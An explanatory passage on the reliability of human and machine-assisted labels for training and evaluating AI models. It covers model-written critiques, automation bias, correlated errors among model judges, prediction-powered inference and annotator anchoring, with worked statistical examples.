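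The experts found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. Based on the reported percentages, I estimate that they reviewed about 182 examples and found about 84 errors, so the models were right in just under half of the disagreements. When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right over two-thirds of the time. This method finds errors efficiently, since the experts read only 28% of the examples.

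Rechecking only the examples where the models disagreed with the original label is a poor way to estimate the total number of errors, because nobody rechecked the other 458 examples. Nahum and colleagues treated the original label as correct whenever the models agreed with it, so any mistake that the models and the original annotators shared stayed in the data.

The procedure also cannot lower the models' combined score. Measured against the original labels, the models were right on 458 of 640 examples, or 72%. The corrections added the 84 disagreements resolved in the models' favor and subtracted none, raising their accuracy to 85%. If the models and the original labels shared the same error on 5% of the unchecked examples, the true figure would be about 81%.

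Most of the increase is probably real, because the experts judged the disputed examples blind. But as with the unchecked satellite images, any procedure that sends people only the doubtful items will miss a model's confident mistakes. If hurried annotators make the same mistakes, looking for disagreements won't reveal them either. To find them, a project has to have people label some randomly chosen items that look fine, without seeing the existing answer.

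## What changes when people judge long answers from language models?

When the output is an essay, a program or a page of advice, a project team has to decide how much of a person's judgment to record. The table shows five common formats for recording it, applied to the chatbot reply that dated the Moon landing to 1968 and ended rudely.

| Format | What the person might record | What training can learn from it |
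|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "The other answer is better" | Which answer to favour |
| Rating | 3 out of 7 | Roughly how good the answer is |
| Marked passage | "July 1968" | Where a fault is |
| Critique | "The landing was in 1969, and the last phrase is rude" | Where the faults are and what is wrong |
| Rewrite | A corrected reply | An example to imitate |

People who mark passages or write critiques are tagging, because they have to find the faults themselves. If a machine supplies the marks or critiques and people approve them, the task becomes verification.

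Comparisons record the least about the answers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people typically spend several minutes on a comparison that yields one bit of information. If both answers give the wrong year and a person picks the politer one, the label doesn't record the error. A rating from 1 to 7 can carry up to about 2.8 bits (log₂ 7), but people may use the scale differently. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had people rate four items side by side because ratings are more consistent within a comparison. Ranking four items also gives the order of all six pairs.

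To summarise such choices, McAleese and colleagues use the Elo formula from chess, which gives each competitor a score *R*:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If one model leads another by 100 Elo points, people prefer its answers about 64% of the time. The reward model in RLHF, which learns to predict people's ratings, turns comparisons into scores in a similar way. Unlike a score, a critique identifies the sentence that needs changing.

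### Why checking stops being quick

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, crowdworkers checked single sentences from a chatbot's answers by searching the web. They checked about 25 an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, compared with 1.6 seconds to accept or reject a box in a photograph. One person would therefore need about 48 minutes to check a 20-sentence answer. Individual workers were right 75% of the time, so they would misjudge about five of the 20 sentences.

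Technical answers are slow to judge even when they are short. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took around 50 minutes to review a piece of code and still missed many bugs. The researchers attributed the missed bugs mainly to contractors making too few comments, and secondly to gaps in their knowledge, such as not knowing a particular software library.

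A machine's proposal can shorten the work of judging a long answer when it points to a specific fault. Confirming that line 12 of a program has a bug is usually easier than finding the bug. But confirming that a program has no bugs requires searching all of it, so a proposal of "no faults" saves time only if the annotator accepts it without checking.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Many projects make a long answer easier to judge by splitting it into claims and checking each one. Suppose a user asks who flew on Apollo 11 and what they did. The chatbot replies that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in July 1969, walked on it for about two and a half hours and brought back 21.5 kilograms of samples. The reply contains five claims: two about who landed, and one each about the date, the walk and the samples. All five are correct, so precision is 100%. But the reply leaves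 out Michael Collins, who stayed in orbit, and checking the five claims would not reveal this.

To find omissions, someone has to list what a good answer should contain. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a language model draw up the list from retrieved documents. A model also rates each fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic, which gives the fact a weight. Then

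$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{total weight of the facts covered}}{\text{total weight of the facts listed}}$$

If the list contains the five facts above and the one about Collins, ordinary recall is 5/6, or 83%. If the three facts about the crew each have a weight of 1 and the other three each have a weight of 0.25, weighted recall is 2.75/3.75, or 73%.

These scores depend heavily on the documents. When models wrote biographies, the retrieved evidence supported no more than about 14% of any model's claims. It neither supported nor contradicted most of the rest, so those claims weren't necessarily false. An annotator who has only the retrieved pages can't tell whether such claims are true either.

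The score also depends on how a project splits an answer into claims. "Armstrong and Aldrin landed in 1968" could count as one wrong claim, with a precision of zero, or as two right claims and a wrong one, with a precision of 2/3. *LongRecall* (2025) recommends splitting the answer and the reference list at the same level of detail, because this choice directly affects how reliable recall is.

Other faults lie in how claims fit together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents a test of texts in which each claim is correct but the overall story is wrong. For example, "The company recalled the heater. Three customers suffered burns" suggests that the recall failed, when the burns may have prompted it. A claim-by-claim check can also miss misleading emphasis. An answer could spend ten sentences on a medicine's benefits and half a sentence on a dangerous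 side effect without making a false claim.

A more elaborate checklist can catch some of these problems. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) include checks for whether steps are in the right order and whether an answer names enough items from an open-ended list. They also penalise contradictions more than omissions. If an answer meets *M* checks, partly meets *P*, misses *S* and contradicts *C*, its score for checks of equal importance is

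$$\frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

An answer that meets six of ten checks and omits the other four scores 0.6. If it instead contradicts two of those four, it scores 2/12, or about 0.17.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.7%, the highest of the 14 models tested, but the researchers had also used it to help create the questions and checklists. Expert annotators verified the checklists, but Gemini 3.1 Pro may still have had an advantage. The caption study by Chun and colleagues showed that a model can have an advantage on a dataset built from its own proposals even when people check them.

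Some projects risk missing errors to save work. For *Counsel* (2026), people judged errors that language models had flagged in records of AI agents' work, and saw only records with at least one flag. The paper acknowledges that this design puts precision ahead of recall.

To reduce automation bias, *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) shows reviewers a model's label for each claim but makes them choose from the full set of labels instead of clicking "approve". This may help, but Berzak and colleagues also made annotators act on every line, and the parsers' suggestions still influenced them.

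### Critiques written by a machine

A machine can also propose faults for people to consider. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They asked people to list as many faults in each summary as they could. Some people worked without help from the model, while others saw up to eight of its critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

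People with help from a model listed about 50% more faults than people working alone. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries rather than 54%, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. These differences could mean only that people had adopted the model's complaints, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writers later judged whether each critique was valid.

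| Summaries with a hidden flaw | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The results on the hidden flaws are good evidence that the critiques helped people find real problems. The share of complaints that were false hardly changed, but the number of false complaints rose by about 70% because people made more complaints.

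People who had the model's help took most of their critiques from it. They adopted about as many critiques as people working alone wrote, which implies that they wrote only about half as many themselves as people working alone did. Part of this drop must be because the model had already listed faults they would have found. If they also searched less carefully, they would be more likely to miss faults the model hadn't listed.

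Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain the faults it can detect. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers compared the quality of:

- an answer chosen at random, which measures the ability to generate
- the answer that the model rated as less likely to be flawed, which measures the ability to judge
- the answer for which the model's critique revealed the less serious fault, according to people, which measures the ability to criticise

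The model's ratings were a better way to select summaries than its critiques, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. For addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques worked better.

The result for summaries matters because a rating alone doesn't identify a fault that people can check. It suggests that the model had information about faults that its critiques left out. But the ratings may have relied partly on other clues. For example, the researchers suggest that the model might recognise the style of a labeller whose answers tended to be worse.

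McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors did. People preferred model-written reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons for naturally occurring errors.

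CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The assisted reviews had fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than the unaided reviews. The assisted contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly removed false problems and did little to find what the model had missed.

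The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating 6% of the time. The difference doesn't measure how much the critiques helped people, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, and these were probably worse to begin with.

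### What newer assistants do to people's judgments

The models in those studies are now far out of date. Newer studies have tested assistants that are often more accurate than the people they help, which makes it harder for people to improve on the assistants' answers.

Jain and colleagues built an assistant that searched the web and gave a verdict on each sentence, with a confidence level based on how often repeated runs agreed. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while the majority vote of crowdworkers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the crowd was right more often (71.3% versus 60.5%). Using the crowd's answers for those sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

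That is a gain of about 30 sentences. At an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour, the human work comes to about 61 hours, or two hours for each extra right answer. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain on new sentences could be smaller.

They next tried nine forms of assistance on difficult sentences. Only one helped people when the assistant was right without harming them when it was wrong. It gave them search results with quotations from web pages, but no reasoning or verdict. With this help, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

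In a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some of that rise may be due to practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate.

Two studies tested a wider range of tasks, including reading long documents and detecting deception. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. In a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed three possible answers in random order. They also tested splitting a task into smaller questions, most of which the AI had already answered.

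| Study | What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% (not significant) |
| Jain and colleagues | The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 71.3% → 86% | Significantly lower |
| Xu and colleagues | Two possible answers | Up 17.4 points | Up 5.3 points (not significant) |
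| Shi and colleagues | Three possible answers | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | Smaller questions, mostly answered | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

These opposite effects don't show up in overall accuracy, which in the study by Shi and colleagues was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with possible answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But a project that already has the AI's answer gains from a person's judgment only when the AI is wrong, and people became much less accurate in those cases. The study's comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups could explain part of the drop.

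The same study shows how much a project could gain by preserving people's independent judgments. On 12.7% of items, groups of three people working without help were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Always choosing whichever answer was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. No rule for choosing between the two answers came close to that. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two sources alone.

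Splitting a task can also leave out the original question. In the study by Xu and colleagues, splitting seemed to help people find facts and read long texts, though the samples were small, but it didn't help them detect deception. For a conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Checking an answer claim by claim can similarly miss that the answer is misleading.

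Overall, assistance has improved people's judgments when it gave them something they could check, such as a quotation or a specific flaw. Lists of possible answers have mostly made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

Sometimes we can't tell from the data which of these has happened. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) had people review AI-generated video advertisements for errors such as a garbled label. When reviewers could see an AI's findings, they marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two people who later reviewed the same advertisements without the findings marked an average of 26%. One person who reviewed them both ways marked 57% with the findings and 19% without.

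The AI's findings may have made up for lapses in attention. Without them, this person marked 25% of scenes in the first third of the advertisements and 12% in the last third. But reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, while only 46% of its findings were right on a separate set of scenes with blind labels. The reviewed scenes probably had more real defects, which would justify a higher acceptance rate. Without blind labels for those scenes, nobody can tell how many of the extra marks were correct. Reviews also took longer with the findings, with a median of 4.1 minutes compared with 2.9 without them.

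### Checking what a neuron responds to

Even a one-word output can take a lot of work to check if it makes a claim about thousands of items. A neuron in an image model produces a number, called its activation, for each image. Researchers use other programs to generate a description, such as "lizard", of what makes a neuron's activation high. Earlier studies showed people the images with the highest activations and asked whether the description fitted. The description "animal" would pass this test even for a neuron that responds only to lizards.

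Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how well a neuron's activation matches the presence of the thing its description names across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 per description, so they had to choose a sample of the images.

A random sample can easily miss rare things. If 1% of the images contain lizards, a random sample of 90 has a 40% chance of containing none. The researchers therefore favoured informative images, mainly those that had a high activation and probably showed the described thing, according to SigLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image. To correct for this, they weighted each image by its chance of selection in a random sample divided by its actual chance, so an image ten times as likely to be picked as in a random sample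 counted one-tenth as much. This gave similar accuracy with about 30 times fewer labels.

Crowdworkers were wrong about 13% of the time, so the researchers also needed a way to combine conflicting answers. They started from a prior, an estimate of the probability that the thing is present, and updated it with people's answers. If each person errs independently 13% of the time, then

$$\text{final odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{0.87}{0.13}\right)^{\text{number of yeses} - \text{number of noes}}$$

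Replacing a prior of 1% for every image with a separate SigLIP estimate for each image cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

Using SigLIP's estimates makes the labels depend partly on machine predictions again. The table shows the final probability with two raters, the number used in the main study.

| SigLIP's estimate | Both say yes | They disagree | Both say no |
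|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 99% | 99.98% | 99% | 69% |

When the two people disagree, their answers cancel out and the label is SigLIP's estimate. With independent error rates of 13%, this would happen for about 23% of images. If SigLIP estimates a 99% probability that a lizard is present, the final probability is still 69% after both people say there isn't one.

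This matters for the study's main result because the top-ranked description method, a version of Linear Explanations, had used SigLIP's labels. It also ranked first with the 1% prior, so its win doesn't depend on SigLIP's estimates. But those estimates increased its lead in correlation over the runner-up from 0.021 to 0.029 on one image model and from 0.028 to 0.052 on the other.

The study evaluated 1,000 descriptions for $720. Using random samples and simpler ways of combining ratings would have cost an estimated $108,000. If SigLIP had helped choose the images without influencing the labels, the cost would have fallen 30-fold, to about $3,600.

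## How can a project tell whether its labels are reliable?

A project can't tell from the finished labels how much a machine's proposals influenced the annotators who saw them. To find out, it needs some labels that the machine couldn't have influenced, or some errors whose locations it already knows.

### Checks that fail when annotators share a proposal

Agreement between annotators is the usual check on quality, but shared suggestions raise it whether or not the labels improve. Taking a majority vote or an average doesn't solve this. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula that shows why. They derived it for people and models estimating how a group would judge a comment, but it applies to any average of *k* scores whose errors are related:

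$$\text{mean squared error} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here *μ* is the average error all the annotators share, *V* is the variance of their remaining errors, and *γ* is the correlation between two annotators' remaining errors. Adding annotators shrinks only the last term.

Suppose annotators score translations from 0 to 100, and their errors have a mean (*μ*) of 5, a variance (*V*) of 100 and a correlation between annotators (*γ*) of 0.3. The mean squared error is 125 for one annotator's score, 69 for the average of five and 55 for the average of a thousand. Showing every annotator the same machine proposal can raise *μ* while bringing their scores closer together, so the labels can look more consistent even though they are less accurate.

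Annotators' own confidence is no better a guide, and easy check questions can also miss the problem. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, suggestions changed the labels a great deal but had no clear effect on answers to the check questions. Easy questions catch people who aren't reading or don't understand the task, but someone can answer them all correctly and still accept a plausible wrong label.

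### Blind samples, planted errors and withheld proposals

Three other checks remain useful when annotators share proposals.

| Check | What the project does | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random blind sample | Has people label randomly chosen outputs without seeing the machine's labels | The machine's precision and recall |
| Planted errors | Inserts known mistakes into the proposals or the outputs | The share of each kind of mistake that annotators miss |
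| Withheld proposals | Hides the proposals on a random share of items during normal work | How much the proposals change people's labels |

Suppose people blind-label 400 chatbot answers and find a fault in 60. The machine flagged 44 of the 400, including 40 of those 60. Its precision is 40/44, or 91%, and its recall is 40/60, or 67%. The recall has a standard error of about six percentage points because it is based on only 60 answers. A project whose outputs rarely have faults would need a much larger sample.

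A project can test its annotators by planting errors. Some should be false labels on sound answers, which show whether people accept wrong proposals. Others should be faults that no proposal mentions, like the nonsense in the translation study, which show whether people still look for faults themselves. The project also needs some proposals that it knows are right, to measure overcorrection.

If an annotator accepts 20 of 50 planted false labels, the estimated undercorrection rate is 40%, with a standard error of about seven points. But that rate applies only to the mix of errors that was planted. If annotators accept 10% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones, a test with equal numbers of each would give a rate of 35%, but if four-fifths of the machine's real errors are subtle, the true rate is 50%. A project that reports a separate rate for each kind of error can reweight them once it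 has estimated from a blind sample how common each kind is.

A project can measure how proposals affect its labels by withholding them for a random sample of items, much as Schroeder and colleagues' study included a group that saw no suggestions. Suppose annotators apply the label "rude" to 14% of 9,000 answers when they see proposals, and to 8% of another 1,000 when they don't. The proposals have raised the use of that label by about six percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. This doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. To find out, someone has to judge a sample of the labels without knowing which were made with proposals.

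The withheld items can also serve as the blind sample, because the machine has labeled them but the annotators never saw its labels. However, annotators who have spent weeks reading the machine's proposals may continue to label as it does even without seeing them. Giving some of the withheld items to annotators who have never seen proposals would test for this.

### Correcting the machine's total

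A blind sample is usually small, while a machine can label everything. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine the two. It starts from the fact that each human label *h* equals the machine's label *f* plus the difference between them:

$$h = f + (h - f)$$

The same is true of averages. A project can calculate the average machine label over all *N* items, and estimate the average difference from the *n* items that people have labelled blind. Adding the two gives

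$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - f_j)$$

The second term raises the total if the machine flags too little and lowers it if the machine flags too much. On average the errors cancel, however bad the machine is. Survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

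When the two sets of items are separate, the uncertainties in the two averages are independent, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-f)}{n}$$

Suppose a machine flags 12% of 10,000 outputs as faulty. On 400 outputs that people labelled blind, people flag 15% and the machine flags 11%. The machine misses a fault on 5% of the 400 and wrongly flags 1%, which accounts for the four-point gap. Adding those four points to the machine's 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

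This is higher than the 15% that people found. The machine flagged 12% of all outputs but only 11% of the sample, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly fewer faults than usual, and the method adjusts for that.

For the standard error, count each missed fault as a difference of 1, each false flag as −1 and everything else as 0. The variance of the difference is then 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.04² = 0.0584. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same expression for yes/no labels in general. The machine's own labels have a variance of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056, so

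$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1056}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.0584}{400}} \approx 0.0125$$

That is 1.25 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would give √(0.15 × 0.85/400), or about 1.8 points. Reaching 1.25 points with human labels alone would take roughly 800 of them, so the machine's labels have about doubled the value of the human ones. (If the 400 come from within the 10,000, the standard error hardly changes.)

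More machine labels would barely reduce the standard error. Even with ten million outputs, it would be 1.21 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 differences. There may also be a limit to how far a better correction could reduce the number of human labels needed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can cut that number by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

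### What the correction depends on

People must label a random sample. If they label only outputs that users complained about, the machine's average error on those outputs is not a reliable estimate of its average error on the rest. A sample from June may also be a poor guide to September's outputs if the chatbot or its users have changed. The machine also must not have trained on the human labels for the 400 outputs. If it had, it would match people better on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

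The labels must also be blind, meaning that people assign them without seeing the machine's. Suppose people in the example saw the machine's labels first and accepted half of its mistakes. The measured difference would fall from four points to two, and the estimate from 16% to 14%. The standard error would also fall, to about 0.9 points, giving a 95% confidence interval of 12.2% to 15.8%. The result would look more precise, but the interval would exclude the 16% estimated from blind labels.

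Finally, the human labels must be accurate, because the method relies on them to correct the machine's errors. If 20% of outputs have faults and people miss a fifth of those, the estimate will centre on 16%, and the confidence interval won't account for the missing four percentage points.

Even when all these conditions hold, the method corrects only the total, not the individual labels. In the example, it estimates that about 1,600 outputs have faults, compared with the 1,200 that the machine flagged, but it doesn't identify which ones the machine missed. The corrected total is enough to compare two chatbots or report a fault rate, but a model trained on the 10,000 labels would still learn from roughly 500 missed faults and 100 false ones.

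The quantity being estimated can be more complicated than a simple share. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to search engines, where people judge individual documents but the score describes the top results for a whole query.

If the machine's labels are poor, the basic method can be less precise than using the human labels alone. For example, if the machine missed faults on 10% of outputs and wrongly flagged another 10%, the standard error would be 2.3 points, compared with 1.8 for the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the machine's labels by a weight chosen from the data, between 0 (human labels only) and 1 (the basic method). In this example, the best weight is about 0.2, which lowers the standard error to 1.7 points.

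### Choosing which items people label

With a random sample, people spend much of their time on items that are easy for the machine. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, instead ask the model how confident it is in each label and send people more of the items it has probably mislabeled. Every item still has some chance of selection, and weights correct for the unequal chances, as in the study of neuron descriptions.

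Suppose the machine's confidence is high for 8,000 outputs and low for 2,000, and people label 200 from each group. Each labeled output then represents 40 outputs in the high-confidence group or 10 in the low-confidence group. If people find two missed faults in the high-confidence group and 32 in the low-confidence group, with no false flags, the machine has missed about 2 × 40 + 32 × 10 = 400 faults, or 4% of all outputs. Without the weights, the estimate would be 34 out of 400, or 8.5%.

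Ideally, an item's chance of going to a person is roughly proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. For yes/no labels, as in the example, an item with a 16% chance of being wrong should be four times as likely to go to a person as one with a 1% chance. This lowers the standard error of the correction from 0.98 points with a simple random sample to 0.77 points.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on politeness in online requests, attitudes to global warming in headlines and political bias in news. With 500 human labels and GPT-4o's labels for every text, the estimates were as precise as if they had used 30% to 319% more human labels. With a simple random sample and full weight on GPT-4o's labels, the result ranged from the equivalent of 17% fewer human labels to 61% more. Some of the method's advantage must come from adjusting that weight, as *PPI++* does, because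 the simpler method kept it fixed.

When GPT-4o's labels were treated as if people had given them, confidence intervals that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time never did for the headlines, and the estimated relationship between wording and attitude was in the wrong direction. Yet agreement between GPT-4o's labels and people's was higher for the headlines than for either of the other tasks, with a kappa of 0.57. Moderate agreement on individual labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a conclusion drawn from the whole set is sound.

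The method relies on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which was true in all three tasks. If the model's stated confidence is misleading, the estimate is still right on average, but it can be less precise than one from human labels alone.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Running several models and checking where they agree is much cheaper than blind labelling, but it works well only if the models make different mistakes.

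Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, combined four models with five sets of instructions to make 20 automated annotators. These labelled 2,459 replies to YouTube videos for qualities such as rationality, and most matched the human label for rationality about 85% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 20 would match the human label on about 4% of the replies, and at least 13 would on nearly all of them. All 20 actually matched on about 20% of the replies, and at least 13 on only about 80%, because the annotators tended to make errors on the same replies.

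In the simulations that best fit this pattern, a fifth of the replies were easy for the models, and their labels for the rest varied around the models' own answer, which could differ from the human one. This also affected the conclusions. The human labels showed no clear link between rationality and whether the video was satire, but in the labels from every automated annotator, replies to satire were more rational. A researcher who checked one model's finding against another's would have thought it confirmed. Choosing the model with the best F1 score wouldn't have helped, because for rationality, models with higher scores had larger biases.

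Five versions of the same model will naturally share mistakes, and three of the five sets of instructions were GPT-4o's rewordings of another. The human labels may also have been wrong in places. But Kohli found a similar problem with nine models from seven families, using items that 100 people had each labelled. The paper estimates how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth from the average correlation *φ* between their errors:

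$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

On the main dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of the 100 people chose, and people were deeply divided on some items.

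Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of its comparisons between two systems, one appeared significantly better only because the calculation ignored shared errors.

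### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A project may want to know whether a model could replace one of its annotators. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests this by measuring how the swap affects agreement. Two earlier tests required the same people to label every item, which rules out many crowdsourced datasets. AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per item, but different people can label different items.

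The test draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. It measures agreement before and after the swap with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but allows more than two annotators. The test repeats this for many random draws, and the model passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10% in at least 95% of them. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall to no lower than 0.56.

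Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed the test in 35% of the 201 pairings, or 47% when each used its best prompting method, though trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One image dataset had independent correct answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

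The test can't detect errors that the model shares with people, because repeating a common human mistake increases agreement. In a simulation of a milder form of this problem, each item had one tempting wrong answer that annotators chose in half of their mistakes. When people and the model were both prone to choosing that answer, the test still passed only 2% of models that were less accurate than the people, and it passed all of the more accurate ones. When only people were prone to choosing it, the pass rate for more accurate models fell to 91%, because a model that avoids a popular mistake agrees with people less.

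These results suggest that the test can compare a model with people, but they don't show that the labels are right. In the simulation, annotators made mistakes independently of each other. The test could easily miss mistakes that people and the model share, such as a false belief about a date. If annotators had already seen the model's proposals, their mistakes would depend on the model's, so the human labels in the test need to be blind too.

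### Measuring an annotator's anchoring

Averages for a whole project can hide differences between annotators. A project can study an individual annotator by beginning with a calibration set, a few items whose labels it already trusts. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, used such a set to reduce the influence of earlier items on the ratings of later ones. Crowdworkers rated how positive customer reviews were, from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from the average that a large group had given the same review.

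People who began with a few very positive reviews gave later ones lower ratings overall, and people who began with a few very negative reviews gave later ones higher ratings. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of being pulled towards an earlier value.

The researchers then had people start with three calibration reviews, chosen by rules such as avoiding an extreme first review and making the third one neutral. For food reviews, the average error, excluding what rounding made unavoidable, was 0.47 points with these reviews, 0.54 with three random ones and 0.58 with none. For hotel reviews, the same rules reduced the error from 0.21 to 0.16.

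Toker and colleagues didn't show people any machine proposals, but a project could adapt the idea to measure how strongly each annotator follows them. It would take items with a trusted score of about 3 and propose a score of 4 for a random half and 2 for the rest. Then

$$\text{anchoring} = \frac{\text{average score after high proposals} - \text{average score after low proposals}}{\text{high proposal} - \text{low proposal}}$$

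A result of 0 means the proposals had no effect, and 1 means the annotator's scores moved as far as the proposals did. If the annotator's averages are 3.4 and 2.8, the result is 0.6/2, or 0.3.

A short calibration set can't measure this precisely for one person. If scores typically vary by 0.8 points, 30 items give a standard error of about 0.15, so an annotator with a result of 0.3 may not differ from one with 0.1. Averaging over 20 annotators reduces the standard error to about 0.03, small enough to compare two ways of showing the proposals.
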